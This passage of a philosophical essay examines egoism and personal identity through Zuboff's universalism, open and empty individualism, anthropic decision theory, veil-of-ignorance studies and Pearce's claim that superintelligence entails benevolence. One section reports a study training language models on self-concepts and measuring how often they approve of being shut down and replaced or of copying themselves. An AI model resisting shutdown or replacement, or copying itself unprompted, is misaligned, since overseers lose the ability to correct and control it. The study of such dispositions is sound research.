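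That is persuasive as long as she wants the same things whatever she remembers. But a selfish agent might remember a promise. If she thinks promises bind only those who made them, she would want to know whether she had made one, so the history of the problem is relevant to her. Selfish agents therefore need a third principle, which treats two situations as equivalent if they offer the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utilities. Armstrong suggests that they could think of it as a deal that each would like all the others to keep.

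### Strangers

Armstrong uses *linkings* to extend his theory to agents who are not identical. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. If two identical agents believe that they will choose the same, they will. If they believe that they will choose differently, they will still reason alike and make the same choice, so their belief will be false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory will act on a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same.

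Armstrong doesn't present this part of the theory as a requirement of reason. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, so they need to negotiate, and he leaves open how. He also says it would be foolish to cooperate with someone who considers only what their own choice causes, because that person wouldn't cooperate in return. If two agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want both of them to cooperate as widely as possible. Without a common ancestor, each agent has to see some advantage in cooperating.

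Adding a stranger in a fourth room, next to the three men who wake up remembering Martin's evening, shows how far this falls short of the value step. Martin can sign an order that gives his three successors 6 units each and the stranger nothing, for a total of 18, or one that gives the successors 5 each and the stranger 15, for a total of 30. He signs the first, and in the morning all three successors are glad he did. Martin has been perfectly impartial among his successors, but that impartiality does not benefit the stranger.

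Harsanyi's observer would have signed for the 30, because he would have had a one-in-four chance of waking up in the fourth room. Martin knew he had no such chance. Updateless decision theory doesn't give him one either. An agent that follows it chooses a plan before learning its position, but its choice depends on the values it starts with, and these may give the stranger no weight.

The stranger might still make a bargain with Martin's successors if he had something to offer them. The dog in Ruth's waiting room could not, because it can't make a commitment or recognise one. Agreements among copies and bargains among capable strangers can produce a lot of cooperation, but they leave out anyone who has neither a shared past nor anything to trade.

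### What a language model counts as itself

Companies already run many instances of the same language model at once, and researchers have begun to study what such a model treats as "I". One candidate is the character it plays. Earlier work found that some models can recognise their own writing after developers have trained them to act as assistants. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) builds on this by having a model play a range of characters and testing which texts it claims as its own in each role. The paper concludes that, so far as the model has a self, it is the assistant character that this training mainly shapes.

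*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) finds that models also tend to favour whichever system their instructions say they are, even when the instructions are false. This preference was stronger in models that were more confident of the false claim that they were Claude, Anthropic's model. The paper acknowledges that models that already favoured Claude might instead have been easier to convince.

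In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tried to give models an identity and observe what followed. They used five models with publicly available weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained separate versions of each model to identify with its weights, running instance, model family, goal or preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short answers about what "I" refers to and when it would cease to exist. The answers expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

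The researchers then described a second, identical deployment and asked each version whether that deployment was "me". They also asked whether it would approve of being shut down and replaced, either by that deployment or by an unrelated system that could do the job equally well, and whether it would approve of making a copy of itself that served no purpose. The table gives the percentage of yes answers, averaged over the five models.

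| Trained to identify with | The identical deployment is "me" | Replacement by the identical deployment | Replacement by an unrelated system | A copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original models) | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

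The original models almost never identified with a perfect copy, so running as many instances doesn't by itself lead a model to count them all as itself. A few hundred words of definition, repeated in different forms, were enough to move the boundary of what a model counted as itself in whichever direction the researchers chose. The results give no reason to think that clearer reasoning would have led to one of the five boundaries over the others.

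The models chose between labelled options in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so we can't infer from the figures how the models would act if they had real control over their copies. But the pattern resembles the one in Martin's four rooms. Versions with a broader idea of themselves were more willing to make way for a copy, and less willing than the original models to make way for an unrelated system. If a model identifies with its weights, its approval of a copy is no more generous than Martin's visit to the dentist, because by that definition it loses nothing when another machine goes on running them.

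## If every experience is one's own

Martin gave the stranger in the fourth room nothing because he expected to wake up only in the other three. If he had expected to wake up in all four, he would have signed the order with the larger total and been just as selfish. Some philosophers think he should have expected this, because they believe there is only one subject, who has every experience. On their view, a man who ignores a stranger's pain is mistaken about who he is.

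### Closed, empty and open

Kolak (2004) named the rival theories in *I Am You*. *Closed individualism*, the common-sense view, holds that at most one instance of you exists at any time and that you continue from moment to moment (Gómez Emilsson 2016, *Ontological Qualia*). Most people would add that you begin at birth and end at death, though someone who believes in an immortal soul can also hold the view.

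*Empty individualism* is the view that a subject lasts no longer than one moment of experience. Kolak uses the term more loosely, for anyone who denies that persons last through time in the ordinary sense, and he includes the Buddha, Hume and Parfit. *Open individualism* is the view that there is only one subject, who has every experience. Kolak defends it and finds earlier versions in the Upanishads, the medieval philosopher Averroës and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger.

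Martin cares only about pains that are his, so what he does depends on which theory he believes.

| Martin's theory | Next year's toothache | The stranger's pain | Has the filling? | Gives blood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed individualism | his | not his | yes | no |
| Empty individualism | not his | not his | no | no |
| Open individualism | his | his | yes | yes |

The middle row is Sidgwick's problem about the series of feelings. In the bottom row, Martin acts as if he had taken the value step, although he has changed only a belief. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, calls this "a widened self-interested concern" and says that altruism would be impossible, since there would be nobody else to be kind to. Retribution would make no sense either, because the subject punished would also have been the victim.

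### Trading brains by the quarter

Zuboff calls his view universalism. He asks you to imagine that a mad scientist has put your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other, and feeds them the same signals, so that both go on having the experience of reading. The scientist exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, too fast to disturb the activity of either. Surely you stay where you are, and the same seems true when he exchanges the second, third and fourth quarters. But by then the two brains have changed places, just as if he had picked them up and swapped them, in which case you would have said that you had moved.

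Zuboff finds it implausible that a difference in history alone could determine where you are. He concludes that there was one experience and one subject all along, at both ends of the table, just as two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* contain one novel and one Huck.

That covers only exact duplicates. To go further, he cites patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. When experimenters flashed the word "spoon" to the right half only, a patient would typically report seeing nothing, then pick out a spoon with the left hand. Suppose you could disconnect your own hemispheres for an evening and send a concert to one and dreary coursework to the other. If a stroke had destroyed either hemisphere, you would have survived in the other. So it is hard to deny either that you would hear the concert or that you would do the coursework.

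If so, two experiences can belong to one subject even though neither is aware of the other. Zuboff adds that the fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago was yours even though you have forgotten it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler made a related objection to John Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, Butler held that memory can reveal that an experience was mine but cannot make it mine. Zuboff thinks an experience is mine because of its *immediacy*, the first-person way it presents itself to whoever has it. All experience has this quality, so he concludes that all experience is mine. On this view, thinking that only one person's experience is mine is like having seen only one red object and supposing that redness belongs to that object alone.

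Butler would have said that the bite of breakfast was yours because you were the person who ate it. Even if all experiences seem "mine", it doesn't follow that they share an owner, just as there are many places even though each is "here" to whoever is in it.

The obvious evidence against open individualism is that people have separate bodies, memories and points of view. Kolak (2004) accepts that these borders exist but denies that they must be boundaries between persons. In *Identity borders*, a chapter of the same book, he tries to show how open individualism *could* be true despite them. To show that it *is* true, he argues that closed individualism is incoherent and that open individualism explains who we are better than empty individualism does.

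That last comparison is a weak point, because the puzzles about brains are a problem for closed individualism but don't favour either of its rivals. Gómez Emilsson's history illustrates this. At 16 he had a mystical experience of oneness, and after thinking about cases like Zuboff's he decided that if he existed from one moment to the next at all, he must be all of consciousness. At 21, after talking with the philosopher David Pearce, he came to think the case for the empty theory was somewhat stronger. He now moves among all three theories, depending partly on his mood and brain chemistry.

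A closed individualist can also reply that some questions about identity have no definite answer, such as whether a table is still the same table when somebody replaces it one plank at a time. Zuboff rejects this because he thinks an experience is either wholly mine or not mine at all. Most of us feel that way about our own experiences, but his argument works only if it is also true in cases involving surgery.

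### The odds against being born

Zuboff has a separate argument from probability, which he considers decisive. On the ordinary view, he says, you would not exist if a different sperm had reached the egg at your conception, and he estimates that 200 million were competing. The conceptions of both your parents had to go right as well. The chance of getting just these three right was

(1/200,000,000)³ = 1 in 8 × 10²⁴.

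If universalism is true, you would have existed whichever sperm had fertilised the egg, as long as anyone conscious existed. Your existence is therefore 8 × 10²⁴ times more probable on universalism than on the ordinary view. By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts with odds of a trillion to one against universalism should end with odds of about eight trillion to one in its favour.

Zuboff compares this to waking up in an enormous hotel full of drugged sleepers. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin many times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a certain pattern. In the easy game, they wake everybody. If you wake up and don't know which game they played, you should strongly suspect the easy one. A visitor learns nothing about the game if the organisers were always going to show him somebody who was awake, though he can see that the sleeper's own reasoning is sound.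 Zuboff calls the inference "egocentric" because you can make it only from your own existence.

The forum post *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing* reproduces a later version from Zuboff's 2025 book, *Finding Myself*, and defends it against commenters. One of them, Dagon, objects that whatever has already happened has a probability of 1. This can't be right as it stands, because if a thousand coins have all landed heads, that is excellent evidence that they have heads on both sides, even though it has already happened.

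Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* raises the objection that only people who exist can wonder why they exist. Zuboff replies that only sleepers who have woken can wonder which game the organisers played, yet they can still draw the right conclusion.

### Who bought the ticket?

A lottery example shows, however, that the hotel differs from conception in one respect. Martin buys ticket 417,233 out of a million. He thinks it equally likely that the organisers will draw one winner or pay out on every ticket. When his ticket wins, he should become almost certain that they paid out on every ticket.

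Now suppose a machine draws one of a million numbers, each matched to a different possible person. It builds the person matched to the number it drew and prints the number on that person's wrist. A woman wakes up and reads 417,233. Whether she should conclude that she would have been whoever the machine built depends on how she describes her evidence.

| Her evidence | Probability on the ordinary view | Probability on universalism |
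|---|---|---|
| Someone exists | 1 | 1 |
| Someone with the number 417,233 exists | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| I exist | 1 in a million | 1 |

Zuboff's argument needs the bottom row of the table. Martin was entitled to reason that way because he had bought his ticket before the draw and would still have existed if he had lost. By contrast, nobody was waiting to find out whether the machine would draw 417,233.

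FlorianH, another commenter on the forum post, makes essentially this objection using the example of a man named Joe. The two theories agree about which people are born, where and when, so Joe's existence can't favour either. The post's defender replies that this takes Joe's existence for granted. But FlorianH doesn't need to assume it, because however unlikely Joe's conception was, it was equally unlikely on both theories.

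The defender also miscalculates. He takes the overall probability of existing to be 1, which gives the theories credences of 0.5 and almost 0, when they should add up to 1. With the correct probability of about 0.5, universalism would get nearly all the credence. But if his existence really had been certain beforehand, he could have learned nothing from it.

A third commenter thinks Zuboff's argument relies on the self-indication assumption. But if we count observer-moments, neither self-indication nor self-sampling favours either theory, because the two theories agree about every observer-moment there has ever been. If we count subjects, self-sampling favours universalism by a factor of 109 billion, but it equally favours solipsism, for the same reason. Adding self-indication cancels the advantage. To get Zuboff's result, we have to imagine a stock of possible people, most of whom never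 live, and treat ourselves as having been among them before we were born.

Zuboff had already needed to repair a similar argument. In 1968 he argued that there must be many physical worlds, because it would otherwise be an incredible coincidence that the laws of nature allow him to exist. Stalnaker pointed out a few years later that someone who survives a long game of Russian roulette can't infer that other people have been playing. Zuboff came to agree. Other worlds would make his existence more likely only if he could have existed in any of them, and in 1981 he took this as a further reason to believe universalism. He could instead have concluded that his existence was no evidence for other worlds.

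He also accepts that universalism changes what a sleeper in the hotel can infer. If I am everyone who wakes up, then I wake up whichever game the organisers play, so I learn nothing from waking about which game they chose. Zuboff would still bet on the easy game, because he would then have more experiences of having been right. Armstrong's Beauty does much the same when she cares about her total winnings.

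### Nobody behind the veil

An attempt to take Rawls literally assumes the same stock of people waiting to be born. Rawls's choosers stand behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides from them who they are. He meant this as a thought experiment, but an essay on an internet forum calls it a mostly accurate description of reality. The essay argues that you could have been born as any conscious being, and that you find out which at birth. Beforehand, it says, you would have wanted those already alive, who now include you, to make sure that you did not enter a life of suffering. On the empty theory this lottery takes place at the start of each moment, while the open theory doesn't need one because you get every life.

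If people really did draw their lives at random, they could use Harsanyi's theorem to work out what to want before the draw. Critics of the essay replied that nobody makes the draw. A person comes into existence with a particular body and history, and there was no earlier self who could have hoped for better ones. One critic asked who is supposed to imagine that they could have been a chicken. You could not have been one, and there is no spirit that might have become either you or the chicken.

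The essay's author agreed that there are no such spirits and defended the exercise as a way to appreciate other people's suffering. It is easy to shrug at torture until you imagine you are about to be tortured. That may be good advice for someone who wants to be more compassionate, but Martin can imagine the stranger's pain vividly and still go home. The author also conceded that someone behind the veil might resolve to put themselves first, whoever they turned out to be.

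One commenter argued that if you might have found yourself at any other point of experience, with quite different tastes, it makes no sense to pursue anything as particular as the joy of scientific discovery, and only pure pleasure is worth aiming at. The commenter thought this could force even a superintelligence to change its utility function, the measure of success it tries to maximise, to the simplest one. The essay's author disagreed, replying that a superintelligence's existing goals would be too deeply ingrained and that it would not want to change them in that way.

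The author is right about this, at least for a machine that judges changes to itself by the goals it already has. Suppose such a machine wants only to prove theorems. If it switched to pursuing pleasure, it would prove fewer theorems, and this would be true even if the machine might have been a mouse.

### A one per cent chance of being everyone

Perhaps one can be moved by open individualism without believing it. In *I am You, and You are Me…. Maybe*, Miller (2010) gave a 49.9 per cent chance that we are all one consciousness and the same chance that we are separate. He left the remaining 0.2 per cent for possibilities such as the universe being fake. He advised readers to hedge their bets and be more compassionate.

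In 2026 another forum writer suggested that uncertainty of this kind might make a superintelligence good. The writer argues that a mind has no evidence of how far its self extends, so it has to allow for the possibility that it is everyone. On this view, a psychopath who understood this would have no principled reason to behave differently from a bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who seeks the liberation of all beings. The writer calls this a hypothesis and hopes to prove or refute it.

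The hedge can work even when the credence is low. Suppose that Martin has a credence of only 0.01 that all experience is his own. He can do something that loses him 5 units and gives 1 unit to each of 1,000 strangers. The strangers' gains are worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units to him in expectation, and he loses the 5 whichever theory is true, so his expected net gain is 5 units.

In general, an egoist with a credence of *p* in open individualism should give other people's experiences *p* times the weight of his own. The table shows his expected gain from helping the thousand strangers and from giving blood, which does him 1 unit of harm and spares one stranger 3.

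| Credence that all experience is his | Helping 1,000 strangers | Giving blood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −4 | −0.997 |
| 1% | +5 | −0.97 |
| 49.9% | +494 | +0.497 |
| 100% | +995 | +2 |

If Martin's credence in the theory is 1 per cent, he should help the crowd but still refuse the nurse's request for blood. He should give blood only if his credence is above one third. So uncertainty gives him some reason to care about other people, but he should give them close to equal weight only if he is nearly sure of the theory. But any credence above zero is enough to justify helping a crowd if the crowd is large enough. At a credence of one in a billion, he should accept the loss of 5 units to help six billion people.

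The source of the credence therefore matters a good deal. Miller splits it evenly because we can't look inside other minds to see whether they share one consciousness. But as Weatherson said about the price of copper, ignorance is not a reason for any particular number. Martin may also think the theory is incoherent and give it no credence.

He would also have to hedge against empty individualism. If he had a credence of 0.7 in it, and the rest in theories on which next year's toothache is his, the toothache's 3 units of suffering would count as only 0.9. He would suffer 1 unit in the dentist's chair, so he should cancel the filling.

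### Whether concern follows the self

All these sums assume Martin should care about a pain to the extent that it is likely to be his. Parfit denied that identity matters in this way. In one of his examples, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him. But he has as much reason to care about each of them as he would have if only that one had survived. Parfit thought psychological connection is what matters, and Martin has almost none with the stranger.

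Zuboff says explicitly that sharing a subject doesn't let two nervous systems communicate. If Martin accepted universalism and so believed he was also the stranger, he would remember the same things as before and feel the same needle. He might decide that what he had always cared about was this one stream of experience, whoever else its subject might be. Armstrong's selfish Beauty had a similar choice of definitions.

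Zuboff writes elsewhere that self-interest is compelling because a pain is *this* one, felt here and now, and on his theory every pain is felt in just that way. But when Martin wishes that *this* toothache would stop, he means the one in his jaw, and he can go on wishing it after he has accepted the theory. People also favour some of their own experiences over others. A man who puts off going to the dentist knows that next year's toothache will be his, but he neglects it anyway. A universalist could neglect a stranger's pain in the same way.

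Martin himself would find this harder, because he thinks he ought to weigh all his own pains equally. Brink defended that principle by arguing that the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. If universalism were true, the same could be said of giving blood. Martin would then contradict himself if he accepted universalism, kept his principle and still refused the nurse. He could avoid the contradiction by restricting the principle to his present life, but he would need a new reason for doing so.

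An agent that doesn't care about its own experiences has no such concern to restrict to only some of them. The man who spent fifty years trying to save Venice would have had no reason to stop if he had learned that the experiences of every tourist there were also his. The machine that wants to prove theorems could accept that every pain in the world was its own and still relieve only those that slowed down the proofs.

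## Whether people who deny the self care more about others

Unlike the theorem-proving machine, most people care a lot about themselves. If that concern depends on believing in a lasting self, people whose belief weakens should come to treat others' interests as closer in importance to their own. Parfit reported that once he came to see identity as a matter of degree, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of other people. But he knew that his argument predicted this change, which may have influenced his report. Psychologists have since tested the prediction on people with less stake in the result.

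### Six months of medicine

Buddhist doctrine, like empty individualism, denies that a self persists from one moment to the next. Many Buddhist philosophers have argued that people who realise this will fear death less and give more freely. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of whom were Christian or not religious.

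First, 520 people rated how much of their present personality, values and goals they would keep after a week, a year and five years, from 0 for "completely different" to 100 for "exactly the same". They also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had a core self that never changes. In a larger sample, 1,585 people answered questions on what frightened them about dying a year from now. Four of these questions concerned the destruction of the self.

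In the last test, the researchers asked 1,181 monastics, Hindus and Americans to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months and a single dose of medicine that would give them six months more. If they didn't take the dose, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. In ten versions of the question, the stranger would gain anything from a month or less to more than five years. Someone who had taken the value step would keep the dose if the stranger would gain less than six months and give it up if the stranger would gain more. The last column shows how many people kept it in all ten versions.

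| | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | no data |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | no data |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (not religious) |

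The monastics denied the self most firmly, feared its destruction most and gave up the least. Yet 95 per cent of them had chosen the absence of a lasting self as a reason not to fear death. When asked how a good Buddhist would answer, thirty Buddhist scholars put the ideal level of this fear at 2.23.

The finding about fear is narrow. When the researchers counted every kind of worry about death, the monastics were no more afraid than most of the other groups. Lay Tibetans also tended to deny a core self, but their fear of its destruction was ordinary, so the study doesn't show that fear rises steadily as belief in the self declines. No lay Buddhists answered the medicine question, so we also can't tell whether the monastics' answers had more to do with Buddhism or with monastic life.

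### Reciting a doctrine and believing it

Nichols and colleagues can't rule out that the monastics were simply more honest, but they see no reason to think that Hindus, Christians and non-religious Americans were all less truthful. The monastics may also have had an unselfish reason to keep the medicine, if they thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's, but the instructions described the stranger as very much like the person answering.

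The monastics may also have misread the scale. On the questions about the core self, 7 meant strong agreement, but on the questions about fear, 1 meant that a statement was totally correct and 7 that it was totally incorrect. The researchers reversed the fear scores afterwards. If the monastics had assumed that 7 meant agreement here too, their real average would have been 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. This would not explain their answers about the medicine, though, because that question used no such scale.

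Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics accept the doctrine without having absorbed it. Every monastic rated their connection to themselves in five years at zero. Taken literally, this means they expected to keep none of their values or goals, which would be odd for someone in religious training. They seem instead to have given the answer they thought was doctrinally correct.

On this explanation, memory and anticipation keep producing a sense of self whatever a person believes. Nichols and colleagues cite the life of Milarepa, a Tibetan saint, who describes finding his mother's bones in the ruins of his old home and being overcome with grief, all as things that happened to him. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that argument can remove and an innate one that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so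 the study tested people who had learned the doctrine but had not done everything it recommends.

That might explain why the monastics were no less afraid than other people, but not why they were more afraid. The researchers suggest that the doctrine removes the belief that one's self continues into another life but leaves the feeling that it continues through this one. Death would then end the only self the monastics feel they have. But the study also found that the monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, which fits poorly with this explanation. *Death and Happiness*, a study of a Tibetan practice of meditation at the time of death, instead holds that Tibetan Buddhists fear death because they understand it intimately, and that they also see dying as an opportunity for enlightenment. A monk who saw death this way might well want six more months of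 life to prepare for it.

*Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* uses the study to separate two questions about Parfit's view: whether a less self-centred attitude to death would be rational, and whether it would console anyone. The same distinction applies to generosity. If every monastic had given the medicine away, that would have shown that the doctrine can change people, but Martin could still have kept his dose without contradicting himself. Since most of the monastics kept theirs, a defender of the doctrine can say that they haven't followed it through, which would be a mistake by their own standards.

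### Money due in a year

Nichols had earlier worked on a set of experiments that had the opposite result. In the first, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (*Selfless giving*, 2013) gave 125 people recruited online a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and let them promise any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Half the participants would receive any winnings in a week, and half in a year. In the one-year group, people who expected to change more gave more, although the correlation was modest (−0.26). There was no such pattern in the one-week group.

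A correlation could have many causes, so in the second experiment the researchers tried to change what 155 people believed. Some read about research suggesting that people's characteristics change over time, and others read that they stay the same. The first group gave away more of the money due next year, but no more of the money due next week. A third experiment, with 140 university students, had the same result. The students who had read about change were also less willing to wait a year for a larger payment to themselves, choosing the later sum about 18 times out of 32, compared with 22 for the others.

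This suggests that they gave more because they cared less about their own future, not because they cared more about children. Suppose a woman values a dollar for a stranger at 40 per cent of a dollar for herself, and then comes to value her own dollars next year half as much as before. The stranger's dollar is now worth 80 per cent as much to her as her own dollar next year, though she cares about the stranger no more than before. She values her own dollars next week as much as she did. Someone like Martin, who gives strangers no weight at all, would still give nothing, and Bartels and colleagues say their prediction holds only for people who already have some wish to help.

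So the experiments give the prediction limited support. People did treat others and their own future selves more equally, but apparently by caring less about their future selves. Caring less about one's future self can also be bad for other people. Bartels and colleagues cite research in which people who felt more connected to their future selves behaved less unethically towards others.

Their fourth experiment is further from showing impartial concern. Participants listed ten people they knew, from their closest friend to someone who could be just an acquaintance, and rated how connected they felt to each one and to their own future selves. They also decided how to split an imaginary $155 between one of these people now and themselves in one to fifty years' time. The final sample was only 68 of the original 199, but an earlier online version with 58 people had a similar result. When people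 felt closer to the other person than to their future self, they gave that person $10 to $20 more, according to Chicago Booth's *Feeling generous*. Someone who shares in proportion to closeness may be generous to a friend but give little to a stranger.

The monastics rated their connection to their future selves at 6 out of 100, while the people in the first experiment rated theirs at 74. If generosity simply increased as that connection weakened, the monastics should have been the most generous group, but they were not. However, they were deciding about months of their lives rather than a few dollars. They may also have been stating a doctrine, while the Americans were predicting how much they would change.

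### The veil of ignorance as an exercise

Researchers can also ask people to imagine not knowing who they are, like Harsanyi's observer, without trying to change their beliefs about the self. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments of this kind with 6,261 people. Participants first said what they would want, purely for themselves, if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision. They then answered the ordinary version of the problem.

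In one experiment, $200 could cure either two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. Some American participants first imagined that they had a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians, as Marketplace's *Want to be fair* (2020) explains, and they were more likely than the others to choose the Indian charity. One participant's decision determined where a real $200 went, but the money was the researchers', so the experiment shows people becoming less partial to their compatriots, not less partial to themselves.

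Other experiments used dilemmas about killing one person to save several. People who had done the exercise were more willing to approve of the killing, but this may be weak evidence about the value step. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who endorse such sacrifices are no more impartial than others when judging how much to give up themselves.

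The exercise could have worked just by making people consider everyone's position. *Moral Decision Making*, a review of research on self-driving cars, attributes much of the effect of such problems to whether people consider both the passenger's and the pedestrian's side. Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 735 people about a car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger, and the other a 9-in-10 chance. Both groups had to think about both positions, but the first was more likely to approve of saving the pedestrians, so having an equal chance of being any of the ten people seems to matter.

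Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) followed up with a question closer to people's own interests. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, they asked whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old arrived first. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. In the first study, 66 per cent of people who had done the exercise said yes, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not. An exact repeat with 1,256 people found a smaller difference, 61 per cent compared with 53, and the researchers broke the answers down by age.

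| Age of participant | Yes, without the exercise | Yes, after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The last figure comes from only 37 people over 60, and it falls to 55 per cent if we include those who failed a comprehension check. Even so, a few minutes' thought seems to have removed most of the difference between old and young. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people give up a bias on reflection. But the exercise tells them to assume equal chances, and someone who knows he is 70 can ask why he should. The researchers say their findings can't settle which policy is right.

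None of the participants in the ventilator study was actually waiting for a ventilator. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* tested whether people would stand by a principle for distributing help after learning that it disadvantaged them. In three of its experiments, people who had chosen behind the veil, without knowing their own position, were more likely to stand by their principle than those who had known it. A fourth found no clear difference. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023), people became self-interested again as soon as they learned their position. Those at the bottom wanted more equality, while those at the top were content with what everyone had chosen.

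Behind the veil, they had chosen inequality that favoured those at the top. In the survey experiments in *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work*, by contrast, people supported Rawls's rule of making the worst position as good as possible, though for neither Rawls's reasons nor Harsanyi's. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, found that the effect of the exercise on dilemmas about self-driving cars seems to depend on the order in which people receive the information. Not knowing their own position influences people, but it doesn't reliably lead them to give everyone equal weight.

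Arguments can also increase giving without any such exercise. Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity* describes a contest to write an argument that would lead people to give more of a surprise bonus to charity than a control group did. One of the organisers and two colleagues had already tried several times and failed. The philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. But feeling appears to matter too. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* compared ordinary adults with exceptional altruists and with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. In all three groups, people with greater empathic ability had more impartial attitudes to helping, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

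## A superintelligence that understands everyone's pain

If people with more empathy are also more impartial, a mind that could feel what everyone feels might be completely impartial. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that it would be. He regards experiences as objective features of the natural world, so on his view a mind that cannot grasp what a torn claw is like for the dog in Ruth's waiting room is ignorant of a fact. He thinks a mind with no such gaps would not favour itself. If he is right, any mind that knows enough will also take the value step.

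Pearce himself raises the objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. He replies that knowledge of other minds comes in degrees. A sociopath knows that the victim is in pain but has a poor grasp of the pain itself, and the rest of us have the same limitation to a lesser extent. Evolution has left each of us with the impression of being at the centre of the world, because animals with that impression had more descendants. Pearce's "full-spectrum" superintelligence would understand how minds feel as well as how they work, and would have lost that impression.

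Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He imagines extending this to every feeling of every sentient being. He thinks that a mind with this ability could not wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel the pain as its own. He accepts that it might still rebuild us into something happier instead of leaving us as we are.

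Suppose that Martin, the egoist who refused to give blood, develops this condition and sees the stranger suffering 3 units of pain. Martin now feels 3 units himself. Giving blood would end that pain but cause him 1 unit, whereas leaving the room would end it without causing him any. Pearce could reply that Martin would then be ignorant again, and so no longer a full-spectrum mind. That is true by definition, but it doesn't give Martin a reason to stay. Pearce also doesn't expect shared feelings to improve people as they are now. He thinks most of us would find mutual mind-reading traumatic, and that most relationships would collapse.

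### Jane orders a hamburger

Pearce defended his view at length on the LessWrong forum. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by forum member crazy88 and a co-author, had borrowed a textbook example. Jane is at a new restaurant and knows nothing about the chef. A good chef would make the monkfish superb and a bad one would make it terrible, but any chef can make an edible hamburger. Whatever the chef is like, Jane would rather have the hamburger than go hungry, so ordering it is more rational than ordering nothing.

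In comments collected as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce calls Jane irrational for ignoring the cow's preference not to have its throat cut, which is much stronger than her own preference. He contrasts her with Jill, who weighs the preferences of everyone her choice affects.

His critics replied that decision theory covers how people can get what they want, but not what they should want. The rule in the example works just as well for Jill, who can agree with Jane about the menu, the chef and the cow but have different preferences. If she minds the cow's death more than an empty stomach, ordering nothing is better for her than ordering the hamburger, whatever the chef is like.

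Pearce then compared other people with one's future self. Suppose Jane and Jill own slaves. Neither can feel the slaves' wish to be free. Jill can't feel her older self's wish not to be poor either, but she still leaves her pension savings alone. He thinks Jane mistakes a limit on what she can feel for a fact about what matters. Yet in his example, Jane admits that the slaves' preference is stronger than hers, so she hasn't underestimated it. She gives it less weight because it isn't hers. The comparison with pensions can't settle whether she may do that, for the same reason that Parfit's comparison of "I" and "now" couldn't settle it for Martin.

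One critic imagined a "Cow Satan" who has studied slaughter for centuries, experienced it in simulation, and knows better than any cow how much cows want to avoid it, but gives that preference no weight. Pearce answered that such a being would be impossible, just as a mirror-touch synaesthete could not wantonly harm others. But he and the critic disagree precisely about whether complete understanding would rule out indifference.

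### From knowing about a pain to counting it equally

Pearce's argument joins four claims that could come apart.

| Claim about the superintelligence | Do the critics accept it? |
|---|---|
| It knows that the pain exists | yes |
| It must simulate the pain, and feel it, to understand it fully | some deny it |
| Feeling the simulated pain moves it to relieve the real one | most deny it |
| It gives everyone's pain equal weight | even some sympathetic critics deny it |

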